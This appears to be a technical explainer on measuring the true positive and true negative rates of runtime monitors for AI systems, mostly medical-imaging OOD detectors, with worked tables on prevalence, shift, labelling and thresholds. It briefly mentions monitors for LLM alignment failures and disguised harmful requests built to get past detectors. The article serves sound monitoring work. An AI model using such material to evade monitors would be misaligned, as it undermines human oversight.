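# Measuring a detector's true positive and true negative rates before deployment, and whether they still hold afterwards

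## What a detector's true positive and true negative rates measure

A runtime detector checks each input or output of an AI system while the system is in use, and either flags it or doesn't, depending on whether it detects a defined condition, such as an unfamiliar input, a wrong prediction or a harmful request. Many engineers call it a monitor. Two numbers describe how well it works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share flagged among cases with the condition, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share left unflagged among cases without it. Developers usually measure both on labelled data before the system goes live, and then rely on them afterwards.

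During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining of the colon that can turn cancerous. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, trained an image model to outline polyps and paired it with a detector that alerts the clinician when an image looks unlike the training data. They counted an outline as correct when its overlap with the true one (shared area divided by combined area) exceeded one half. The model was right on 87% of test images that resembled its training data, and on 74%, 71% and 33% of images in three collections from other sources. It produces outlines in the same way for all of these images, so without a detector the clinician gets no warning when an image is like those in the collection where the model was usually wrong.

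### From score to verdict

The *event* is the condition the detector should catch. In the polyp system, it is an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, one unlike the model's training data. A case is a positive if the event is present and a negative if it is absent, regardless of the detector's output.

Most detectors compute a number for each case, the *score*, and compare it with a fixed cut-off, the *threshold*. One detector that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tried scores a new image by the distance between the polyp model's internal encoding of it and the nearest encoding of a training image. It flags the image if that distance exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also some correct flags, so TPR falls as TNR rises. The two rates therefore describe a detector at one threshold.

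The score is only a stand-in for the event, so some of its errors can't be fixed by changing the threshold. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) describes a detector for a different event, a badly drawn polyp outline. The score measures how closely a second model's outline agrees with the first's, on a scale from 0 to 1, with low agreement suggesting a failure. For one image the agreement was 0.79, but the first model's outline scored only 0.47 against the true polyp, because both models had made much the same mistake. A detector that flagged everything below 0.7 would have missed this failure. A threshold above 0.79 would have caught it, but would also flag every good outline with the same or lower agreement.

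### The two-by-two table

Suppose that the developers of a detector collect 1,200 labelled cases for the validation phase, the evaluation before deployment in which they set the threshold and measure the two rates. The event is present in 200 cases and absent in 1,000. (The numbers are invented, and they will serve as the running example throughout.) Each case has a true status and a verdict, which makes four possible outcomes:

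| | Event present | Event absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 true positives | 50 false positives |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 950 true negatives |
| Total | 200 | 1,000 |

Each rate comes from a single column:

- TPR = 180 / 200 = 0.90
- TNR = 950 / 1,000 = 0.95

In medicine, the true positive rate is called sensitivity and the true negative rate is called specificity. The false positive rate is one minus the TNR, or 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 in this example.

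Youden's index, J = TPR + TNR − 1, combines the two rates. It equals the flag rate among positives minus the flag rate among negatives, which is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 in the running example. A perfect detector has a J of 1. A detector that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so its J is 0, as is the J of a detector that flags at random. The detectors in the polyp system had a lower J than the running example. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues report a balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR, of between 0.55 and 0.75 on polyp images, which corresponds to a J between 0.10 and 0.50.

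J is useful, but it cannot replace the true positive and true negative rates. *Beyond accuracy*, an article on how diagnostic tests err, compares two tests with the same J of 0.75. The first has higher sensitivity but produces frequent false alarms. The second has higher specificity and makes fewer errors overall when 20% of patients have the disease. When that share rises to 30%, the first test errs less often than before and the second errs more often, although J is unchanged for both. The two kinds of error also rarely cost the same. In an illustrative costing of the polyp system, based on American figures, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues put an unnecessary call to the clinician at $1,955 per patient and a failed detection at $6,735.

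### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two columns of the table, and the mixture depends on how common the event is. Write r for the event rate, the true share of cases in which the event is present. Then:

accuracy = TPR × r + TNR × (1 − r)

The share of flags that are right, which medicine calls the positive predictive value and machine learning calls precision, also depends on r:

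share of flags that are right = TPR × r / (TPR × r + (1 − TNR) × (1 − r))

Keep the detector fixed at a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.95, and let only the event rate vary. Out of 10,000 inputs one should expect:

| Event rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% | 90% |
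| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% | 99% |

At an event rate of 10%, two in three flags are correct. At 1%, the same detector with the same threshold produces more than five false flags for every correct one, because there are many more negatives for each positive. A clinician would experience these as two quite different tools. Accuracy rises slightly between the two cases, even though a smaller share of the flags is correct. At 1%, a detector that never flags anything has higher accuracy than this one, although it catches no events.

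An unflagged input is less likely to be a missed positive when the event is rarer. About 1.2% of unflagged inputs are missed positives at an event rate of 10%, compared with about 0.1% at an event rate of 1%.

Medical statisticians have long taught this with similar examples. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for test developers, describes a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When half the population has the condition, 82% of the test's positive results are right, but when one in twenty has it, only 19% are. The guide warns against comparing tests by their predictive values unless the populations had the same prevalence (the medical term for the event rate). The warning also applies to detectors. In the validation table above, 180 of 230 flags are right, or 78%, but that figure is mostly a result of the developers' decision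 to collect one positive for every five negatives.

The same dependence causes problems when monitoring a system over time. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, note that accuracy and precision change whenever the classes become more or less common, even if the classifier separates them as well as before, and that this can trigger false alarms in monitors tied to the error rate. They recommend tracking recall (another name for TPR) and specificity instead. In their experiments on synthetic and real data streams, an alarm based on these two rates raised no excess false alarms when only the class proportions changed.

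### Where the measurement falls in runtime verification

Runtime verification is the practice of checking a system's behaviour while it runs. Engineers use it in spacecraft, aircraft and distributed computing, where the possible states of a system are too numerous to test in advance. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, adapt it to neural networks. In their account, the instrumentation turns the system's behaviour into something measurable (the score, in a detector). The monitor compares that measurement with an acceptable range and gives a verdict, and the verdict can trigger a fallback such as handing the case to a human. They lay out the development process in five steps:

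1. Define the system's requirements, such as correctness, privacy or safety.
2. Identify the critical data paths: the inputs, intermediate results and outputs where a failure could break a requirement.
3. Design and build a monitor for each threat on each of those paths.
4. Assess the monitors, and tune them.
5. Deploy the system, and store logs so that developers can later find and fix the failures that the monitors missed.

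The worked example is a diagnostic assistant for heart disease that reads heart recordings, ultrasound images and patient records. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors check the incoming data, and if they flag the data as unfamiliar, a clinician makes the diagnosis instead.

TPR and TNR belong to the fourth step. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue that monitors need testing because they are software too, even though the appeal of runtime verification is that it spares developers from having to test for everything beforehand. They add that testing a monitor is easier than testing the network because a monitor has a narrower task and a single binary output. To check an OOD detector, they suggest altering some training images and seeing whether the detector flags them. This is a reasonable unit test, but it measures TPR only on the alterations that somebody thought to make.

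Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give runtime monitoring a similar place in the life cycle of a safety-critical system, and describe its purpose as making sure that design-stage assumptions remain valid in operation. A detector's TPR and TNR are such assumptions, because developers fix their values before deployment and everyone who later interprets a flag relies on them.

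### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the validation data and the data the system receives in deployment. The term is ambiguous in the polyp system, because the detector is also meant to detect a shift, between the model's training images and the current image. Whether the detector's two rates still hold depends on whether the positives and negatives in deployment resemble those in the validation set.

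**The event becomes more or less frequent.** This is usually called prevalence shift or label shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard medical example, in which the share of patients with a disease differs between regions and changes over time. In the polyp system, a hospital might start using an unfamiliar type of camera in more of its examination rooms, so that OOD images go from 1% to 10% of the total, while OOD and in-distribution images each look the same as before. In the running example, the share of flags that are right would rise from 15% to 67%, with TPR and TNR unchanged.

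**The cases within a class change.** *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes two ways this happens in medicine. A new scanner or imaging protocol changes how the same anatomy appears, and a disease can also affect the body differently in a different population. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that start to blur, and a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Many papers call such examples covariate shift, which strictly means that the mix of inputs changes while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For the polyp detector, the validation positives might come from one unfamiliar camera and the deployment positives from another, whose images are more like the training data. Both sets are OOD, but the detector would probably miss more of the deployment positives.

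**The relation between input and correct answer changes.** Castro and colleagues use the term "annotation shift" for one version of this, in which two hospitals with different grading scales give the same image different labels. The correct answers for a detector of harmful requests can also change whenever the provider rewrites its usage policy, since the same request may have been acceptable last month and be a violation now.

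The inputs alone cannot reveal this last kind of change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates this in a small experiment with TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data. The experimenters permuted the class labels of the evaluation data and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy collapsed, but a shift detector that uses only the inputs fired no more often than it had without a shift, because its inputs were identical. When the experimenters changed the class proportions instead, the detector caught the change reliably on seven of ten datasets. It missed the change on two datasets where the classes are so similar that even a large change in proportions barely alters the inputs.

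Real deployments often combine several of these changes. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain-tumour model that is built on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and younger patients. Both the images and the proportions of tumour types change.

### The constancy assumption

Anyone who uses the TPR and TNR measured in the validation phase during deployment assumes that the detector's rates are the same in both. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues state this assumption in the polyp work. They take both rates from the detector's initial evaluation and use a formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate the event rate from the observed share of flags, noting that this "assumes that the TNR and TPR are constant".

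They need the assumption because deployment data have no labels. With labels, a hospital could fill in the two-by-two table again every week and recalculate the rates, but if it already knew which images were OOD, it would not need a detector. Castro and colleagues note more generally that clinical data after deployment lack ground-truth annotations, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess.

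When labels are available, they tend to arrive late or cover only some of the cases. Prati and de Faria give the examples of card fraud, which a bank confirms only weeks after the payment, and of lending, where the lender learns the outcome only for the applicants it accepted. Using a detector can also limit which cases get labelled. If a clinician reviews only the flagged images, the hospital can fill in only the top row of the table. It can then work out what share of the flags are correct, but it can't calculate the TPR because it doesn't know how many positives are among the unflagged images.

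Medical textbooks support this assumption, treating sensitivity and specificity as properties of the test that do not depend on how common the disease is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* adds the conditions that the reference standard be the same and that the settings and study populations be similar. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment of the positive and negative predictive values* attributes the invariance to a stricter premise, that disease status is the only variable affecting the test's outcome. In the polyp system, that premise would give every OOD image the same chance of being flagged, whichever camera took it. But if a detector scores images by their distance from the training set, an image from a very strange camera lands far beyond the threshold, while one from a slightly strange camera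 may not reach it.

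## Deciding what the detector is supposed to catch

In the running example, the cases are already sorted into 200 positives and 1,000 negatives. To sort them, developers have to decide what event makes a case positive, what counts as one case, and whose judgement settles a case's true status. A TPR of 0.90 means very little without these decisions, because the same detector can have quite different rates on the same data under different definitions.

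Published rates often lack clear definitions. Pinconschi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to compare two tools that predict when a neural network is wrong. Both tools had published true and false positive rates, but their code computed these rates differently, and it was hard to tell whether the terms meant the same thing for both.

### An unfamiliar input or a wrong prediction

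For a detector that guards a predictive model, the event to catch could be an out-of-distribution (OOD) input or a wrong prediction. Many researchers use OOD inputs as a stand-in for errors, reasoning that a network does well on data like its training data and badly on anything else. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues against this substitution.

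"Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and calls every other input out-of-model-scope. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the task and the training data, but whether it is out of scope depends on the particular model, so two networks trained on identical data will usually have different scopes. An OOD detector can therefore discard a correct prediction on an unfamiliar input, and even an ideal one will miss a model's errors on familiar inputs.

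To see how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues took three common image datasets and paired each with nine OOD sets: three of images from classes the network had never learned, three of blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three of adversarial images, altered slightly to make the network fail. They ran the resulting 27 OOD datasets through two network architectures, then simulated a perfect OOD detector by labelling each image as in-distribution or OOD according to the set it came from.

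The perfect detector did not score perfectly when judged on catching the network's errors. Its median recall on new classes was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these experiments. On altered and adversarial images, its recall was even lower, and it also rejected many correct predictions. It rejected no correct predictions on new classes, because a network cannot correctly name a class it has not learned.

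In a comparison across the 54 combinations of dataset and network, the ranking of six real monitors changed with the event they were meant to detect. For example, the monitor with the highest recall of errors did not have the highest recall of out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

The polyp system gives a sense of the size of the gap. Its model is right on 87% of familiar images and on 33% of images from the hardest outside collection. Suppose a detector flags every image from that collection and no others:

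| Event | Share of images that are OOD | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD image | any | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong outline | 50% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Wrong outline | 10% | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Suppose the detector flags every OOD image and no familiar ones. In a test set of 1,000 images, 100 of them OOD, the model gets 67 of the OOD images and 117 of the familiar ones wrong, so the detector catches 67 of the 184 errors. If 500 of the images are OOD instead, it catches 335 of 400. Its TPR against errors therefore falls from about 84% to 36% only because OOD images are rarer. The median of 0.93 also partly reflects how many new-class images the experimenters put in each test set.

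### The case for OOD detectors

The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* defends OOD detectors as a safeguard against errors. It objects to the usual benchmark, which tests whether a detector flags letters given to a network trained on digits, and considers it more valuable to catch subtle changes that make the network less accurate without changing an image's content. It argues that OOD detectors measure how much support an input has in the training data, and that a network can't predict reliably without such support. In a polyp case study, using OOD detectors this way cut the expected lifetime cost per patient by "upwards of 40%" compared with a conventional system.

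In a more detailed costing, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues estimate that having a clinician handle every patient would cost about $1,925 per patient. Without a detector, the polyp system costs more than that once about 40% of the images are OOD. Adding the detector raises that threshold to about 90%.

These are good reasons to install the detector, at least at those illustrative prices, but weaker reasons to treat its OOD rates as error rates. The costing counts a call to the clinician as "necessary" only if the model would have been wrong, so a correct OOD flag can still lead to an unnecessary call. The position paper also describes support in the training data as only a necessary condition for reliable prediction. The 13% of familiar images that the model gets wrong have plenty of support, so a perfect OOD detector would pass them all. The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest,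 since both care about errors and neither is satisfied with the new-class benchmark.

Later work mostly supports keeping the two measurements separate. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) found that complex OOD detectors lost their advantage over a simple baseline when tested on failure detection. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did poorly at detecting failures.

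In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network in two ways on a set of everyday images. One version was better at telling those images from handwritten digits, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own mistakes. They propose using one score and threshold for unfamiliar inputs and another for doubtful predictions. This helped a lot when the OOD images were very different from the training images, but only marginally when they were similar. Their evaluation counts every accepted OOD input as a failure, which is right for new classes but wouldn't suit the polyp system, whose model is often right about OOD images.

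It is also unclear whether the detectors actually detect OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common methods test whether the model is uncertain or whether its internal features are unusual, and that neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier hadn't been trained to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. A standard distance-based score ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from the training classes only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.

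Guérin also co-wrote a more conciliatory proposal. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) treat OOD monitors and error monitors as complementary, and add a third monitor that checks whether the system is operating under its intended conditions. They tested all three on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model made an error on 20.2% of ordinary test images. Of all these images, the OOD monitor, which checks simple properties such as brightness and saturation, rejected 4.1% that the model got wrong and 15.0% that it got right. That works out to a TPR of 0.20 (4.1/20.2) and a TNR of 0.81 (1 − 15.0/79.8) against errors. The monitor flagged 20% of the images with errors and 19% of the images without, which is barely better than flagging at random. The error monitor, which looks at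 the model's internal features, had the same TPR but a TNR of 0.92.

With light random noise added to the images, the OOD monitor caught every error, but it also rejected more than 99% of the images that the model handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice, and they count it as a success because the monitor's job is to reject corrupted images. That is fair if the event to be detected is corruption, but a reader who saw only the TPR of 1.00 might wrongly conclude that the monitor can tell the model's errors from its correct outputs.

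On the ordinary images, the three monitors together caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct images. The 48% is close to the sum of what each monitor caught separately, which the researchers take as a sign that the monitors complement one another. I put less weight on this than they do, because three monitors flagging images independently at random, at the same rates, would also have caught about half of the errors.

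### Unlike which data, and by how much

A team that chooses the OOD event still has to decide which inputs count as OOD. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no obvious step at which the images become OOD, and moving the boundary by one step would turn thousands of negatives into positives.

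If the detector is supposed to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, the definition also has to specify which data they are OOD relative to. Language models have seen so much text that developers of monitors can't easily find inputs the models haven't seen. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes a workaround in which the researchers trained their own monitors on data with every example of certain failures removed, then tested the monitors on those failures. The failures are OOD relative to that restricted training set, but not always relative to the text on which the underlying models were first trained.

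A technical name also doesn't make clear what a detector should catch. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" to mean that the model's internal representation lacks the features the model normally relies on, whether or not the prediction is wrong.

The definition should include the version of the monitored model, even when the event is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 OOD detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. Detection varied widely between the networks, and training methods that raised accuracy above the standard level tended to make detection slightly worse. An update that improves the model may therefore change the detector's rates.

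The simplest answer to the dispute is to label both OOD inputs and wrong predictions, and report the detector's true positive and true negative rates for each. The OOD rates help estimate how often unfamiliar inputs arrive, and the error rates show how many wrong predictions get past the detector.

### One input, a batch or a whole trajectory

A robot's attempt at a task consists of many steps, and a detector may give a verdict at each one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) counts the whole attempt, or trajectory, as one case. A failed attempt is a true positive if the detector raises a warning at any step, and a successful attempt is a true negative only if the detector never raises one.

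Under this rule, longer trajectories raise TPR and lower TNR. Suppose that a detector has the rates of the running example at each step, 0.90 and 0.95, and that the event occurs at exactly one step of each failed attempt. For an attempt of n steps:

trajectory TNR = 0.95^n

trajectory TPR = 1 − 0.10 × 0.95^(n − 1)

| Steps | Trajectory TPR | Trajectory TNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
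| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

At 50 steps the detector catches nearly every failure, but it also interrupts 92% of successful attempts. It is no better at recognising the event than at one step. Most of the gain in TPR comes from having 49 more chances to raise a false alarm, because a false alarm during a failed attempt counts as a catch.

The calculation assumes that verdicts at different steps are independent once the true status of each step is known. But neighbouring video frames look almost the same, so a detector that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next. If all the verdicts in a successful attempt were identical, the trajectory TNR would stay at 0.95 however long the attempt lasted. The trajectory TNR of a real detector is usually somewhere between 0.95 and the value in the table, and the only way to find out where is to measure whole trajectories.

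Agia and colleagues avoid the assumption by setting the threshold on whole trajectories. One of their detectors adds up how much the robot's planned actions change from step to step. They compute the final total for each successful validation attempt and choose a threshold that only a small share of these totals exceed. Because the total never decreases, an attempt that ends below the threshold never crossed it. This limits the false alarm rate per attempt if new successful attempts resemble the validation ones. They also report how long the detector takes to raise a warning, which matters because a warning at the last step counts as a true positive even if it comes too late to help.

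Batches create a different problem, because one batch can contain both in-distribution and OOD images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested their method on batches of up to 64 images and assumed that no batch was mixed. They argue that shifts tend to come in clusters, which is plausible for video from a single procedure, but note that this may not hold for a cloud service that receives images from many places. If 10% of images are OOD and arrive at random, about 97% of batches of 32 will contain at least one, and almost all of those will be mixed. A mixed batch can't be entered in the two-by-two table until somebody decides how many OOD images make it a positive. In Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' experiments, mixed batches increased the errors in estimated accuracy so much that analysing images one at a time worked better.

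Rates for one unit therefore can't be used as rates for another. The sample size also changes. Grouping the running example's 1,000 negatives into trajectories of 50 steps would give only 20 cases.

### When the labels are wrong

The two rates compare the detector's verdicts with labels, and labels contain mistakes. Suppose that the detector's true rates are 0.90 and 0.95, but 2% of the 1,000 validation "negatives" are really positives:

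| True status of the labelled negatives | Cases | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Positive | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 933 |

The measured TNR is 933 / 1,000 = 0.933 instead of 0.95. The detector has not changed, but its apparent false positive rate has risen by a third, because 18 correct flags now count as false alarms. In general, if a share m of the labelled negatives are really positives:

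measured TNR = TNR − m × J

Since the loss is proportional to J, the same labelling mistakes cause a larger loss for a good detector than for a poor one. They matter most for detectors with very few false alarms. A detector with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.999 would flag about 19 of these 1,000 cases, and 18 of the flags would be correct. Its false positive rate would appear to be 1.9% when it is really 0.1%.

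This assumes that the detector flags mislabelled positives as often as other positives, but the cases that confuse a human labeller can also confuse the detector. If it missed all 20, the measured TNR would be 0.951, and nothing would look wrong. The validation set would actually contain 220 positives, of which the detector caught 180, so its true TPR would be 0.82, not 0.90. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when the labels come from an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's answers) and the detector is built on a similar model.

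A random sample of unflagged cases needs checking as well as the flagged negatives, which are the apparent false alarms. In the table, rechecking only the flagged negatives would recover the 18 correct flags but leave the 2 misses among the negatives, which would raise the measured TPR slightly, to 0.91.

Some label problems come from how the event is defined rather than from carelessness. Researchers commonly label images by origin, treating test images from the original dataset as in-distribution and images from any other dataset as out-of-distribution (OOD). In the runway study, Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images against the written description of the system's intended conditions, and only 64% met it. The other 36% would be negatives if the detector were supposed to catch images unlike the training data, but positives if it were supposed to catch images outside the intended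 conditions.

Keeping only the images that annotators agree on will probably make the measured TPR too high. Guérin and colleagues discuss a benchmark that includes an image as OOD only if two annotators independently label it OOD. This removes doubtful labels, but it also removes borderline images, which a detector is more likely to miss.

Whether a prediction is labelled an error also depends on a cut-off. The polyp study requires an overlap of 0.5, but the runway study requires 0.7 because a landing aircraft needs a more precise position. A stricter cut-off relabels some correct predictions as errors, which can change both of the detector's rates.

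### A specification to write before collecting data

A single page is enough to record these decisions. For the polyp system it might contain the following:

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Main event | The image comes from a camera model that is absent from the training data |
| Second event, with its own pair of rates | The model's outline overlaps the true outline by 0.5 or less |
| Versions | The exact polyp model and detector; a change to either requires a new measurement |
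| Unit | One image |
| Rule for grouped verdicts | None for single images; for batches, the share of OOD images that makes a batch positive |
| Flag | A distance above the threshold; a missing or "uncertain" verdict also counts as a flag |
| Source of truth | The camera model recorded in the image file; for outlines, two specialists, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Label check | Someone who has not seen the detector's verdicts relabels a random sample of positives and negatives |

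## Collecting validation data and setting the threshold

Once the developers of the polyp detector have defined the event, they need images that meet the definition (positives) and images that don't (negatives). Negatives are easy to get. If OOD images make up 1% of what a hospital records, a thousand images from its examination rooms contain about 990 negatives, and these resemble the negatives in deployment because they come from the same rooms. Collecting 200 positives from the same stream would mean checking about 20,000 images, and all 200 might come from a single unfamiliar camera in use that month.

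The TNR estimate is therefore usually more reliable than the TPR estimate. Even if the developers labeled nothing and counted all traffic as negative, the measured TNR in the running example would fall only from 0.95 to 0.94, because just 1% of the traffic is positive. TPR has no such shortcut because it depends on what the positives look like, which often nobody knows before deployment.

The negatives also need to include familiar inputs that look different from usual. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detectors, adds blurred, restyled and resampled images of familiar classes to the negatives, because these changes don't alter the class. Every method tested did much worse with these images included. If the event to detect is an unfamiliar camera, a blurred image from a familiar camera is a negative, and a TNR measured only on sharp images will be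 too high.

### Where the positives come from

Recorded failures of the system have the great advantage of being real cases. But the records include only failures that have already happened and that somebody noticed. If people noticed them because an earlier detector flagged them, a similar new detector will look better than it is.

Confirming such cases can take a lot of work. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) looked for positives among the labelling mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. An earlier relabelling of 50,000 images had left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using an AI-written description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes. Another 962 belonged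 to one of the classes, and the annotators left out the remaining 980 because they couldn't settle them. The 655 are probably harder than average positives, since the people who built ImageNet had missed them.

Data from another site or camera are easier to find. The OOD images in the polyp study come from other medical centres with different equipment, and they include differences that nobody would think to simulate. But these differences occur together, so a detector that flags images from another hospital may be responding to the camera, the patients or the file compression. A new camera at the original hospital would share only some of these differences. Different collections can also contain the same images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) reports that the same photograph of an igloo appears in ImageNet and in Places, which researchers often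 use as OOD data for ImageNet models.

A third option is to hold out one class, such as trucks, from the model's training data and use pictures of that class as the positives. The labels are exact, and the detector can't succeed by spotting a different camera or style. However, this tests only the detection of new classes, so it doesn't work for the polyp system, which has a single class. It also requires retraining, and the detector's rates on the retrained model may differ from its rates on the deployed model.

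The retraining is easy to skip by mistake. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test on documents in which the data used to fit the detector still included the "out-of-distribution" class. The detector's AUROC (the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative) was 0.326, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the class properly removed, it was 0.911. The leak made the detector look worse because it had learned to treat the supposed positives as normal. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no sign that taking positives from a separate dataset causes this problem.

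Synthetic corruption, such as added noise or blur, is very easy to produce, and developers can choose its severity. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest it for teams that have no OOD data, though they note a dispute over whether generated test cases resemble deployment at all. The main danger is that the corruption leaves a trace that is easier to detect than any real shift. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older OOD sets for a similar reason, because visible artefacts in the images made detection trivial. Corrupted copies of the same image also don't count as independent cases.

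Finally, people can construct positives to get past the detector, such as adversarial images or disguised harmful requests. If the deployed system will face attackers, the validation set needs cases like these, because they don't arise by accident. But they cover only the tricks their makers thought of, and they go out of date. ImageNet-O, for example, consists of images from new classes that an older network, ResNet-50, confidently assigned to familiar classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on a stronger network, the best one caught 82% of these images, about the same share as in an ordinary set of new classes.

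### How much the choice of positives matters

Benchmarks give an idea of how far TPR can move when only the positives change. In the table below, ImageNet images are the negatives, and each detector's threshold is set to pass 95% of them, so TNR is always 0.95. The first column of rates comes from De la Jara and colleagues. Their detector uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and scores an image by how clearly one class name fits it better than the others. The second column comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, an accurate image classifier, and reported the best one for each set of positives.

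| OOD images | Group in OpenOOD | TPR, CLIP detector | TPR, best of 21 on EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| NINCO | near | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Textures | far | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| iNaturalist | far | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | not included | not tested | 0.35 |

Choosing the best detector separately for each set makes the last column optimistic. But the same detector was best on NINCO, Textures, OpenImage-O and Fi-ImageNet-1k, and its threshold depends only on the negatives. So one detector at one threshold can have a TPR of 0.94 or 0.35, depending on which positives the developers collected.

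The original *OpenOOD* (2022) called a set near-OOD if only the content of the images is new, and far-OOD if their style is obviously different too. Near sets are usually harder, but the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by how well detectors did on them, so part of the gap in the table comes from the sorting. When sets are grouped by content, detectors sometimes do better on the near set. When the familiar classes were the 100 in CIFAR-100 (a collection of small everyday images), the CLIP detector caught 11% of a near set, CIFAR-10, and only 2% of a far set, photographs of places. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports a similar result for models that locate objects in a scene, with one method finding 16.5% of the unknown objects in the near set and 10.1% in the far set.

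Some OOD images are harder to detect than near-OOD images. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes tests on "adjacent" OOD data, which overlap even more with the training data, such as the same face with a different expression.

A high score on a benchmark also doesn't carry over to a new task. De la Jara and colleagues compared seven detectors on image collections ranging from birds to satellite pictures. At a TNR of 0.95, every detector missed more than 80% of the OOD images in at least one collection. The developers of the polyp system can use benchmarks to shortlist detectors, but they need their own positives to get a usable TPR.

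### Three separate sets of data

Developers need one set of data to fit the detector, another to set its threshold and a third to measure its rates. For example, the polyp detector that scores an image by its distance to the nearest training image would give every training image a score of zero, because each one is its own nearest image. A threshold set on those scores would also be zero, and the detector would flag practically every new image. The effect is smaller for most detectors, but images used for fitting still tend to look more typical than new ones, so the threshold ends up too low and the detector raises more false alarms than planned.

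The second separation, between the data used to set the threshold and the data used to measure the rates, is easier to forget. In the running example, 950 of 1,000 negatives pass. If the developers chose the threshold so that exactly 950 of these negatives would pass, they set the TNR to 0.95 rather than measuring it. From here on, the example assumes that they used other negatives to set the threshold. De la Jara and colleagues describe a proper split for deployment, with 1,000 images for fitting, another 1,000 for setting the threshold and the official test images for evaluation. For their published benchmark figures, however, they follow the usual convention and set the threshold on the test negatives. This is harmless for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure their TNR.

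With a thousand negatives, reusing them to set a fixed-TNR threshold causes only a small error. The bias is larger if the developers choose the threshold that gives the best result. For example, a detector with random scores has a true J of zero at every threshold, but some threshold will separate the validation cases slightly by chance. With 1,000 negatives, the highest J on those cases will average about 0.05 if there are 200 positives and about 0.13 if there are 20.

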